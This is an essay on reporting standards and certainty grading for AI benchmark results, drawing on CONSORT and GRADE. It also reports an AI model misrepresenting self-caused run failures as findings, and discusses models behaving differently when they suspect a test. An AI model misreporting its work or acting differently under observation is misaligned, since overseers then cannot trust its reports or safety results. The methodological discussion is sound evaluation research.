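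Suppose the rival correctly answers every question the first model did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 4–0 would occur about 13% of the time. Suppose instead that the rival gains 14 questions and loses 10. The scores are still 87 and 83, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 54% of the time. Neither result is conclusive, though the first is clearly better evidence for the rival. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the evaluator publishes the results for each question or an interval that takes the pairing into account.

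### Forty missing tasks

The flow diagram is probably the item that benchmark reports could adopt most cheaply. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 500 programming tasks. Software errors interrupt 40 of them, and the evaluator drops these. The agent solves 300 of the 460 tasks it completes. Its score depends on what happens to the other 40:

| Treatment of the 40 dropped tasks | Calculation | Score |
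|---|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 300 / 460 | 65.2% |
| Count them as failures | 300 / 500 | 60.0% |
| Count them as successes | 340 / 500 | 68.0% |

A rival that solves 310 of the 500 tasks with no interruptions scores 62%. It ranks below the first agent if the evaluator leaves out that agent's dropped tasks, and above it if the evaluator counts them as failures. A reader who saw only "65.2%" and "62%" would not know that the ranking depended on this choice.

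Leaving out the 40 tasks amounts to assuming that the agent would have solved 65.2% of them too. This is plausible if the errors were random, as when a server failed overnight. It is less plausible if the software crashed on tasks that needed a lot of memory or time, which are likely to be harder than the rest. The usual confidence interval around 65.2%, about four points either way, doesn't cover this uncertainty because it treats the 460 completed tasks as a fair sample.

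How to count the errors also depends on their cause. If the agent deleted a file that its own tools needed, the task should count as a failure, because a user would have had the same trouble. Scoring out of 500 is the nearest equivalent to an intention-to-treat analysis, but it can be too harsh if the evaluator's internet connection dropped, which is not the agent's fault.

Unlike trial investigators, evaluators can rerun the missing tasks, but they should set the rule for doing so beforehand. Rerunning only the interrupted tasks is reasonable, but if evaluators look through the failures and rerun those they find excuses for, the score will rise, because they don't check the successes for similar problems. A short statement would be enough, such as "500 tasks were started, server errors interrupted 40, all 40 were rerun once, and N of those were solved."

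### How much a template should fix

The network's members agree that evaluators should describe their methods and that report templates help them do so. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members could not agree on how flexible the templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. For instance, an agent's score may depend heavily on its scaffold, but a multiple-choice test has no scaffold to describe.

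A rigid template makes reports easier to compare and omissions easier to spot, since a blank box is more obvious than a missing sentence. But ISED warns that an overly rigid template could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Medicine had a similar debate when CONSORT replaced the rigid format of SORT. A short core list for every benchmark, with additions for agents or AI graders, would follow the pattern of CONSORT and its extensions. VERSIO-AI is designed as an add-on, which suggests that at least some people in the field are already thinking this way.

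Secrecy is a harder problem for a template, and CONSORT offers little help with it because trial investigators seldom have a reason to hide their methods. ISED recommends openness by default but lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons; successful ways to get past a model's safeguards; and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. It argues that withholding a few questions will do little about the training-data problem, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

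ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. When evaluators cannot publish the questions, they can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps give harmless invented examples. This lets readers judge the method but not the questions, so they could not discover, for example, that a third of the answer key was wrong. Someone outside the evaluation team would have to inspect the full set for them, and a template could at least include a line for recording who did so.

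## Arguments for and against a required reporting checklist for benchmarks

The argument for making evaluators follow a reporting checklist has four premises:

1. Benchmark reports leave out information that readers need.
2. A checklist would lead evaluators to supply it.
3. Somebody is able to enforce the checklist.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

A voluntary checklist could do some good even if nobody could enforce it, but a requirement needs all four.

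### What benchmark reports leave out

The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. It grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each one for the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, these were only the temperature and the maximum output length. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. For agents, it also checked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and never found either.

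These figures probably overstate how much evaluators fail to disclose. A setting counts as missing if it is not in the database, and software that copies a score from a leaderboard may miss a temperature given in an appendix. Some reasoning models do not let users set a temperature. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. This difference may arise because outsiders are more likely to use shared software that records settings automatically.

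Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its 28 descriptive fields filled in. The figure is low mostly because their own project had imported detailed documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with this documentation were 93% complete, while the rest were 11% complete.

Missing settings would matter less if several groups had tested each model, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but others are too large for chance to explain. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2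 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%, though Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

Gringras and Salahshoor, who wrote the VERSIO-AI checklist, audited academic papers instead. They found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on applied tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. By their estimate, 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general and not about the models tested. They could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers:

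| What the paper disclosed | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---:|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| When the evaluation took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting that the audit tracked | 1.2% |

The papers with available text were not a random sample, since more of them came from medicine and education. A single AI model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, extracted the information, although Gringras and Salahshoor compared its labels for the abstracts of 231 papers with those of two people. The evaluation date appeared in 28% of the medical papers and 5% of those on coding, while an earlier audit of leading medical journals found it in 50.9%. Reporting varies so much by field that the 18.4% figure is a poor guide to any particular one, though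 none of these rates is good.

The missing dates also affected the audit's main result. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each paper's model lagged behind the best one available at the time, using an index of model capability from Epoch AI. The median lag was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For papers without a date, they assumed that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. The median rose to 14.8 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.8 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median was 3.5. Those papers may have come from more careful researchers, so without a one-line date in every paper, we can't tell whether the typical paper tested a slightly old model or a very old one.

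Some papers name the model only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. In the audit's main analysis, Gringras and Salahshoor treated "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. When they instead inferred the model from the date, the median lag fell to about 9 points.

### What conference checklists have changed

Several machine-learning conferences already make authors complete a checklist. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP) in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether their paper reported items such as the number of parameters in each model, but they could answer "no" and still submit.

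Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten items they could compare had become more common. This is only weak evidence that the checklist helped, because earlier researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures are self-reported. Other habits in the field may also have changed. The improvement did not continue, as the answers hardly varied across the four conferences.

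Authors can overstate what they have done. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS in 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers put the share at 27.7%. Some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, and 74.4% of the final papers did link to code. At the NLP conferences, submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than that trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without considering the questions.

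Even accurate checklist answers did not always affect acceptance decisions. About 77% of reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful, and they rated papers with code as more reproducible, but papers with and without code had nearly the same acceptance rate. The conferences also accepted 28.9% of papers whose authors admitted that they had collected new data without describing how or sharing the data.

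Later NLP conferences used a stricter form, on which authors say where in the paper each item appears or explain why it doesn't. EMNLP, one of these conferences, published the completed forms for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith because the explanations were very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves, for example by stating that a study had no human participants and also that the paper describes their pay.

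These results concern only the forms, and an author who rushed the form may still have written a thorough paper. A short explanation can also be adequate. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would eliminate empty answers but might only produce longer excuses. Asking for the information itself would probably help more, because an author can tick "temperature reported" without checking but has to look up the setting to write "0.7".

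A checklist probably does some good by reminding authors of things they are willing to report. There is much less reason to expect it to change what authors report if they are careless or have something to hide, unless someone compares the completed checklist with the paper. The medical experiments are consistent with this, since an expert's check improved reports more clearly than reminders did.

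### Who could enforce a checklist

Unlike a medical investigator, a company that releases a model does not need a journal, because its scores reach customers on the day it posts them. Each of the other possible enforcers has some leverage, but over different people:

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | Refuse to publish a paper | They see few developers' results, and publish months after the test |
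| Conferences | Reject a submission | Volunteer reviewers have little time to check forms |
| Preprint servers | Decline to post a paper | They do not normally review how researchers did the work |
| Leaderboards | Refuse to list a score | The developer can publish the score elsewhere |
| Developers | Adopt a common format for system cards | They would be policing themselves |
| Buyers | Make disclosure a condition of the contract | Small customers have little bargaining power |
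| Governments | Require disclosure by law | Current laws focus on severe risks |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose rejecting papers that omit the most important settings. This could work for academic research, but it would not apply to developers' system cards, which probably matter more to customers and governments.

Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose everything, because a flattering score may attract customers and investors even if it depends on an unusual setting. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, contrast AI with clinical trials and aviation, where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports provide information that companies would otherwise have little incentive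 to publish.

The law has begun to require some disclosure. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluations. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

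California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, emphasizes publication more. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false answer could have more serious consequences than one on a conference form.

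Neither the code nor SB 53 requires developers to publish an item-by-item account of how they ran each benchmark. SB 53 usually would not cover a coding score on a launch page, because the score is not an assessment of catastrophic risk. But legislators or regulators could add a short list of required settings to these existing duties without creating a new enforcement system.

Buyers may have more bargaining power than they realise. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suggest it may have been standard wording that nobody had thought much about.

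A US federal agency could not easily have accepted such a clause. Under guidance from 2025, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use, and their contracts must leave them free to do so. An agency could also ask bidders for a completed benchmark checklist. A vendor that had prepared one for the government could then give it to other customers with very little extra work. The checklist would not replace the agency's own testing, since a fully documented benchmark may still have little to do with the agency's work.

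### What a requirement would cost

The most important items take little effort to report. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences are enough to give the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper is about the best available AI or a lesser model. Evaluators already know most settings because they need them to run the test. Explaining why tasks were missing, or reporting how many prompts the evaluator tried and discarded, takes more work. A long checklist for every benchmark would be harder to justify, especially for developers who already describe many of the same things in a system card.

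A checklist should also keep disclosure separate from demands for better experiments. Unlike a requirement to name the model tested, a requirement to test the newest model with every available tool could exclude researchers who cannot afford it.

Trade secrets are a good reason to exempt particular items. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts or missing tasks, but might learn a lot from a private scaffold or a description of the training data. A developer could say that its scaffold is private and give a second score with a public one. Similarly, evaluators can report how many questions they asked and who graded the answers without publishing instructions for making a weapon. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow. A checklist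 could likewise allow "withheld", with a reason, as an answer.

A checklist also should not require evaluators to publish their tasks. Dave and colleagues used a simulation of developers, customers, investors and a regulator to explore the effects of keeping tasks private. Withholding the tasks and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The simulation depends on many invented assumptions, and the paper presents it only as a source of hypotheses. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more disclosure is always better.

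A more serious objection is that models change faster than a checklist can be revised. The CONSORT Group took five years to complete its latest revision. A benchmark checklist written in early 2024 would have had no item for whether reasoning was on, because the first models with a reasoning mode came out later that year. It might have required the temperature, which is now irrelevant for some models. An outdated requirement can lead evaluators to report obsolete settings and omit the ones that matter.

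Some checklist items are unlikely to become obsolete. Readers will still need to know which model the evaluator tested, when, on which tasks, with how many attempts, and what happened to tasks that failed to run. They need this information even more for old results, because they can't rely on their memory of what was normal at the time. A required checklist could contain only these items, and a small committee could update a separate list of technical settings every year.

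Premature standardisation can also mislead readers. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete record as evidence of a good evaluation, when it shows only that they documented it. The CONSORT Group warned against the same mistake with trials. For this reason, Evaluation Cards gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

With these limits, the burden seems modest. A short checklist that requires values and allows justified omissions is much easier to defend than a comprehensive form.

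### Software instead of forms

Evaluation Cards is also an alternative to asking authors to fill in anything. Reuel and colleagues argue that developers have not widely taken up earlier documentation forms, partly because the forms duplicate work. Their system assembles a record from material that already exists:

1. It imports scores and settings from leaderboards and from the output of common evaluation programs.
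2. It adds a description of each benchmark, which a language model has compiled from papers and online repositories.
3. It matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".
4. It flags missing settings, shows whether a score came from the developer or an outsider, and points out where sources disagree.

Readers can choose a technical view, which lists the missing settings, or a plain-language summary. The system can cover a company's launch page as easily as a conference paper, without the company's cooperation. It can also reveal conflicts between sources, such as the spread of scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, which no author could have reported on a form about a single evaluation.

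The database provides some evidence against manual forms. Almost everything in it comes from automatic extraction, but developers can choose to report whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. That field was empty in every record, although the system was new and developers may not have known about it.

The main limitation is that software cannot extract information that nobody reported, such as runs that a developer discarded without mentioning them. The language model's descriptions may be accurate but omit something important, and the matching step can merge two different benchmarks or split one in two. The system also has no structured field for whether a model had trained on the tasks, although Reuel and colleagues plan to add one.

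Evaluation programs can export the model version, prompts and settings to a file, and a conference or regulator could require that file instead of asking authors to copy out the details. A short form could then cover only what the program cannot record, such as why authors excluded tasks or which earlier runs they discarded. An evaluator could still falsify the file, but that would take deliberate effort, whereas it is easy to tick the wrong box carelessly.

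### Rerunning the benchmark

A reader who doubts a benchmark score can sometimes rerun the test far more quickly than anyone could repeat a five-year drug trial, so one could argue that complete reporting is less important for benchmarks than for trials.

Complete reporting makes reruns more useful, so the two are not really alternatives. Rerunning a benchmark can reveal mistakes that a report would not, but the second evaluator needs to know how the first one ran the test. If a developer reports 99% and an outsider gets 85%, the outsider cannot tell without those details whether the developer made a mistake or used a different prompt. The second result also needs its own report, or readers will have two unexplained numbers.

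Rerunning is also less common than the argument assumes. Only 1.8% of the pairs in Evaluation Cards had results from more than one party. Developers were the sole source more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%), perhaps because agents can be expensive to run and their scaffolds hard to reproduce.

Benchmark evaluations often cannot be rerun. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep and run an open model, but a closed model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can change or retire it. Readers then have only the original report and whatever records the evaluator kept. Outsiders also cannot repeat a test that used an unreleased model or private tasks.

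Even a successful rerun may give false reassurance if the evaluator reported only the best of many prompts. Somebody who repeats the test with the same prompt, model and questions will probably get the same result without learning that the other prompts did worse.

### Testing the plan on the next model

Registering a plan does not prevent this kind of selection if the researcher can already test the model in secret. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a plan for a model that does not yet exist. Researchers would use current models to choose the prompts, settings and analysis, register these choices with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model released.

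Thomas and colleagues tested this on studies that use language models to label data, not on benchmarks. They chose two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of daily food diaries. Neither day was lower on average, so the models should have picked the second day about half the time.

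The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on a series of models. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. When a combination gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it also gave one on the next model that produced valid answers. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

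They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment in March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model failed on Grok. The wait is usually short, averaging 14.5 days from a random registration date to the next qualifying release.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was so low. 100 coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. If the next model's answers were unrelated to the previous model's, about 69% of the false results would therefore have disappeared anyway, close to the 73% observed. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance with 100 pairs. The experiment mainly shows that small deviations due to chance do not last.

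The reviews provide a better test of larger errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written when it received them in batches. The next model to give valid answers labelled none as AI-written under the same prompts and settings. The method also seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model did.

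For benchmarks, the approach would suit claims about a method, such as a prompt that is supposed to raise scores on any model. It would not suit a developer's claim that its new model scores 88%, since testing a different model cannot confirm that score. Developers, unlike outside evaluators without early access, can also use their own models before release, so they could still tune a plan in secret.

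Claims about what AI cannot do are also hard to test because models keep changing. Suppose a researcher finds that current models fail at a kind of medical diagnosis, registers the test, and sees the next model pass. Her original prompts may have been unfair, or the new model may be better. To find out which, she would also have to run the registered test on an older model that she had not used to develop the test.

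## Grading the certainty of claims based on benchmarks

Researchers can report a benchmark score fully and still exaggerate what it shows. Oh searched the abstracts of papers from six major AI conferences in 2025 and found the phrase "state of the art" in 20% to 41% of them, depending on the conference. Some of these papers may have used the phrase only to describe earlier work. But when researchers use it to describe their own model, their evidence is often just a higher average score across a set of tasks.

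Oh wants conferences to make authors match their words to their evidence, and cites medicine as a field that changed its habits collectively. According to Oh, CONSORT and GRADE both improved practice "by mandating the honest reporting" of existing experiments. This fairly describes CONSORT's purpose, though its effect on reports seems to have been modest. It does not describe GRADE, whose users rate evidence that other people have already reported. Oh proposes three tests that anyone can calculate from published scores, rather than using GRADE's method.

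### Three tests of a model's lead

The tests are for leaderboards that average scores over several tasks, where a "task" is usually a whole dataset or an exam subject with its own score. For each task, subtract model B's score from model A's to get A's lead, which may be negative. With k tasks:

- effect size = average lead / standard deviation of the leads
- win rate = number of tasks on which A is ahead / k
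- breakdown point = smallest number of tasks whose removal wipes out A's average lead / k

Oh calls A's lead fragile if the effect size is at most 0.2, the win rate is at most 60%, or the breakdown point is at most 20%.

In an invented example with ten tasks, A is 20 points ahead of B on one, 1 point ahead on three and 1 point behind on six. Its average lead is 1.7 points and the standard deviation is 6.5, so the effect size is 0.26, which passes. But A wins only 40% of the tasks, and removing the one with the 20-point lead would put B ahead, so the breakdown point is 10%. A has the better average, but a reader who concluded that A is better at most tasks would be wrong.

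Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 for time series) on ten public leaderboards. The table's last column gives the share of pairs with a statistically significant difference on a Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired scores.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Tasks | Failed at least one of Oh's tests | Significant difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions | 57 | 39% | 75% |
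| Open VLM | Images and text | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench | Language-model skills | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena regression | Tables | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena multiclass | Tables | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena binary | Tables | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Time series | 72 | 62% | 58% |
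| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Time series | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Across all 1,702 pairs, about 52% fail at least one test. This supports Oh's statement that more than half of top-model comparisons are fragile, but only narrowly, and most pairs pass on four of the leaderboards. Counting ten leaderboards is also generous, since TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and datasets, but one squares the errors, which gives more weight to datasets with large errors and raises the failure rate by 13 points.

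### What a failed test shows

The tests measure the pattern of a lead more than its certainty. Suppose A's true effect size is 0.15, which fails. With 57 tasks, the average lead would be about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about 4.7 standard errors, and there would be little doubt that A has the higher average, but an effect size of 0.15 would still fail.

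Adding tasks to a benchmark helps to rule out luck, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the three measures, which are all ratios. This affects Oh's conclusion that larger benchmarks would not solve the problem. Oh takes as evidence that, when sampling subjects from HELM MMLU, 30% of pairs failed a test with seven subjects and 39% with all 57.

Passing the tests doesn't prove a real difference either. On Open ASR, 54% of pairs passed all three tests but only 9% differed significantly, because a comparison across only eight datasets has little statistical power.

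The benchmark can also cause a failure. VBench scores videos on 16 dimensions, and a model that does well on some may do badly on others. Oh accepts that a low win rate can come from such conflicts or from weak performance, and that the tests cannot show which is the cause. A failed test therefore means that the evidence does not support a stronger claim that readers may assume from A's higher average, such as that A wins on most tasks or would still lead if a few tasks were different. It does not show that the higher average is false.

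Oh therefore proposes more careful wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", accompanied by the win rate and effect size. This is good advice and easy to follow, but it doesn't grade certainty in levels as GRADE does. The tests also cover only part of what a GRADE user would consider. They are most relevant to inconsistency, and they don't cover whether a model had trained on the tasks or whether the tasks resemble work that people do.

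### A review that used GRADE

One team has applied GRADE's reasons for rating down to machine learning. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means choosing for each input which part of a model, which model or which agent should handle it. For example, a router might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The studies used such different benchmarks and baselines that the team could not average their results. It instead counted how often studies of each kind of method reported an improvement, and then rated its own findings:

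| Finding | Certainty | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Most routers select one or a few options instead of blending many | Moderate | Indirectness |
| Inside a model, methods that blend options report better quality more often, and lower computing cost less often, than the standard method | Low | Risk of bias, indirectness |
| Systems where a language model directs other agents report lower cost less often than systems that search for a good workflow | Very low | Risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision |
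| Fixes for one kind of routing would also work for another | Very low | Risk of bias, and no study tested it |

Mai and colleagues rated the certainty of every comparative claim about performance as low or very low, mainly because researchers chose the baselines for their own methods, and a weak baseline could make a method look good. They judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Only 25% of the studies reported repeated runs or any measure of how much the results varied.

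The ratings did identify at least one doubtful result, an apparent trade-off between quality and cost. Across 20 families of methods, those that more often reported better quality less often reported lower cost, with a correlation of −0.54. But the correlation was only −0.13 among studies from named journals and conferences, and Mai and colleagues rated the certainty of the finding very low.

The team's use of GRADE has several problems. According to the methods section, comparative claims start at low certainty, but according to a note to the ratings, all ratings start at high. The finding about blending has two main concerns, which would lower it to "low" from a high start and to "very low" from a low start. The published rating is "low", which fits the high start.

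The team's tool for judging bias also excludes contamination and repeated runs from its overall result. Of the studies that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address contamination, yet the team rated 51% of all comparisons at low risk of bias. A reader could easily take that rating to mean that a comparison has no serious problems.

Language models also extracted most of the data, and two independent extractions assigned a study to the same family only 69% of the time. The ratings concern patterns across a field, so they do not show how well GRADE would work for the more common claim that one model is better than another.

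### When there is too little information to rate

A second review kept contamination in its assessment, and found that it usually could not rate it. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, considered whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and molecules. Rezaee judged that medical tools for assessing bias did not suit comparisons of this kind and wrote a new one with six domains. Applying it to the 43 studies that mattered most to the review gave 258 ratings:

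| Domain | Low risk | High risk | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the study include a strong, specialised rival? | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| Did all the models have the same information? | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| Did they have the same computing budget, or did the study at least report it? | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Did the study address contamination? | 9% | 2% | 88% |
| Did the score measure the property in the claim? | 35% | 9% | 56% |
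| Did anyone other than the developers test the model? | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| All ratings | 32% | 13% | 55% |

The last domain is never rated unclear because a reader can judge it from the authors' names. Excluding that domain, 66% of the ratings are unclear.

With so many ratings unclear, grading is nearly impossible. Treating every unclear rating as high risk would put 68% of the studies in that category, while giving the studies the benefit of the doubt would put 13% there. GRADE reviewers regularly make this kind of judgement about trials, but they usually have more information. The missing facts here include some of the easiest to report, such as how much compute each model used.

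Rezaee was the only assessor, so it is unknown whether anyone else would have given the same ratings. "Unclear" means that Rezaee could not settle the point from the sources consulted, not that the study was flawed, and some studies may have contained the answer elsewhere. Still, only three studies had a low risk in at least four domains and a high risk in none. All three were re-analyses or tests that removed part of a system to see whether it mattered, and none introduced a new system.

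A scale for benchmark claims may therefore need a separate answer for "not enough information". *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for AI agents. It places each released agent on one of eight levels according to how well its developers built in safeguards, and separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation alone to independent testing. When Naik, Poudel and colleagues tried it on 30 public agents, they left 12 without a level because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files.

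Naik and colleagues also found that the judges gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level when they saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 when the selection of evidence changed. The scheme rates software engineering, not benchmark claims, and its developers have not yet validated it. But two people grading a benchmark claim could probably disagree for the same reason, if one had read only the launch page and the other the system card.

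### GRADE's five concerns in a benchmark comparison

Each of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty has a reasonable counterpart:

| Concern | In medicine | In a benchmark comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Poorly concealed allocation, lack of blinding, missing patients | Contamination, unequal settings, dropped tasks, test awareness |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree | Models rank differently on different benchmarks |
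| Indirectness | Other patients, surrogate outcomes | Tasks or scoring unlike the work in question |
| Imprecision | Few patients or events | Few tasks or repeated runs |
| Publication bias | Unpublished trials | Unreported benchmarks, runs or settings |

#### Contamination and unequal settings

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks unaided, and has also memorised the answers to a random 10%. It would have solved 60% of the memorised tasks anyway, so memorisation raises its score by 4 points, to 64%. That gain is larger than many of the leads that developers advertise. If another model of similar ability had memorised the same tasks, the comparison would hardly change. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether one model had more exposure to the tasks than the other, which developers rarely disclose.

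Rezaee describes a case where overlap between training and test data seems to have had a large effect. Developers of Tabula-8B, a language model for predicting values in tables, reported that it beat leading specialised methods by 5 to 15 points when it had few examples to learn from. Other researchers later found test data in its training data that standard deduplication had missed. They also trained the same underlying model to follow general instructions, but not on tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

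Poor settings can also bias a result against a model. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

#### Test awareness

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this probably matters little for claims about its ability, as long as it makes the same effort as it would otherwise, but it can matter a great deal for claims about safety, which depend on how the model behaves in real use.

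Suppose a model breaks a rule in two of 100 simulated office tasks. In 60 of the runs, its written reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test, and both violations occur in the other 40. The violation rate is 2% overall but 5% in the runs where the model mentioned no suspicion. The rate when the model suspects nothing may be even higher, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. But suspicion may not explain the difference between the two sets of runs. For example, the model may have suspected a test mainly in tasks that gave it little reason to break the rule.

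GRADE reviewers consider which way a bias would push a result, and reviewers of benchmarks can do the same. If test awareness makes a model more careful, they have reason to doubt only good safety results. However, a model that treats everything in the test as unreal may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the direction of the bias is not always obvious. Evaluators can learn more by making the same tasks more realistic and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, reviewers have less reason to lower the rating. Test awareness could count as either risk of bias or indirectness, but reviewers should not lower the rating twice for it.

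#### Selective reporting

A developer can run many benchmarks in many ways and publish the best results. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a case where the lower score is also public. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. That score may well better reflect what Astra can do with the right software, but comparing it with a rival's score from the standard software would be unfair.

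Developers can also omit results for whole benchmarks. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically useful work. There may be an innocent explanation, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran the test. Reviewers of drug trials can look for registered trials that were never published in a journal, but benchmark runs have no comparable public record. The closest substitute is to check which benchmarks a developer reported for its previous model but not for the new one.

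Academic papers have similar gaps. In the routing review, 47% of studies of blending methods gave no result for computing cost, compared with 19% of studies of selection methods. Of the blending studies that did report cost, 43% claimed a saving, or only 22% of all blending studies. Mai and colleagues also found that papers in named journals and conferences reported better quality somewhat more often than preprints did (79% versus 74%), as one would expect if reviewers prefer positive results.

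#### Inconsistency

Averages can hide disagreements between benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In mathematics, Astra set a record of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

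A GRADE reviewer would not necessarily rate this evidence down, because the subject explains the difference in scores. Separate claims about mathematics and software would be better. As in medicine, though, the reviewer should propose such explanations before looking at the scores.

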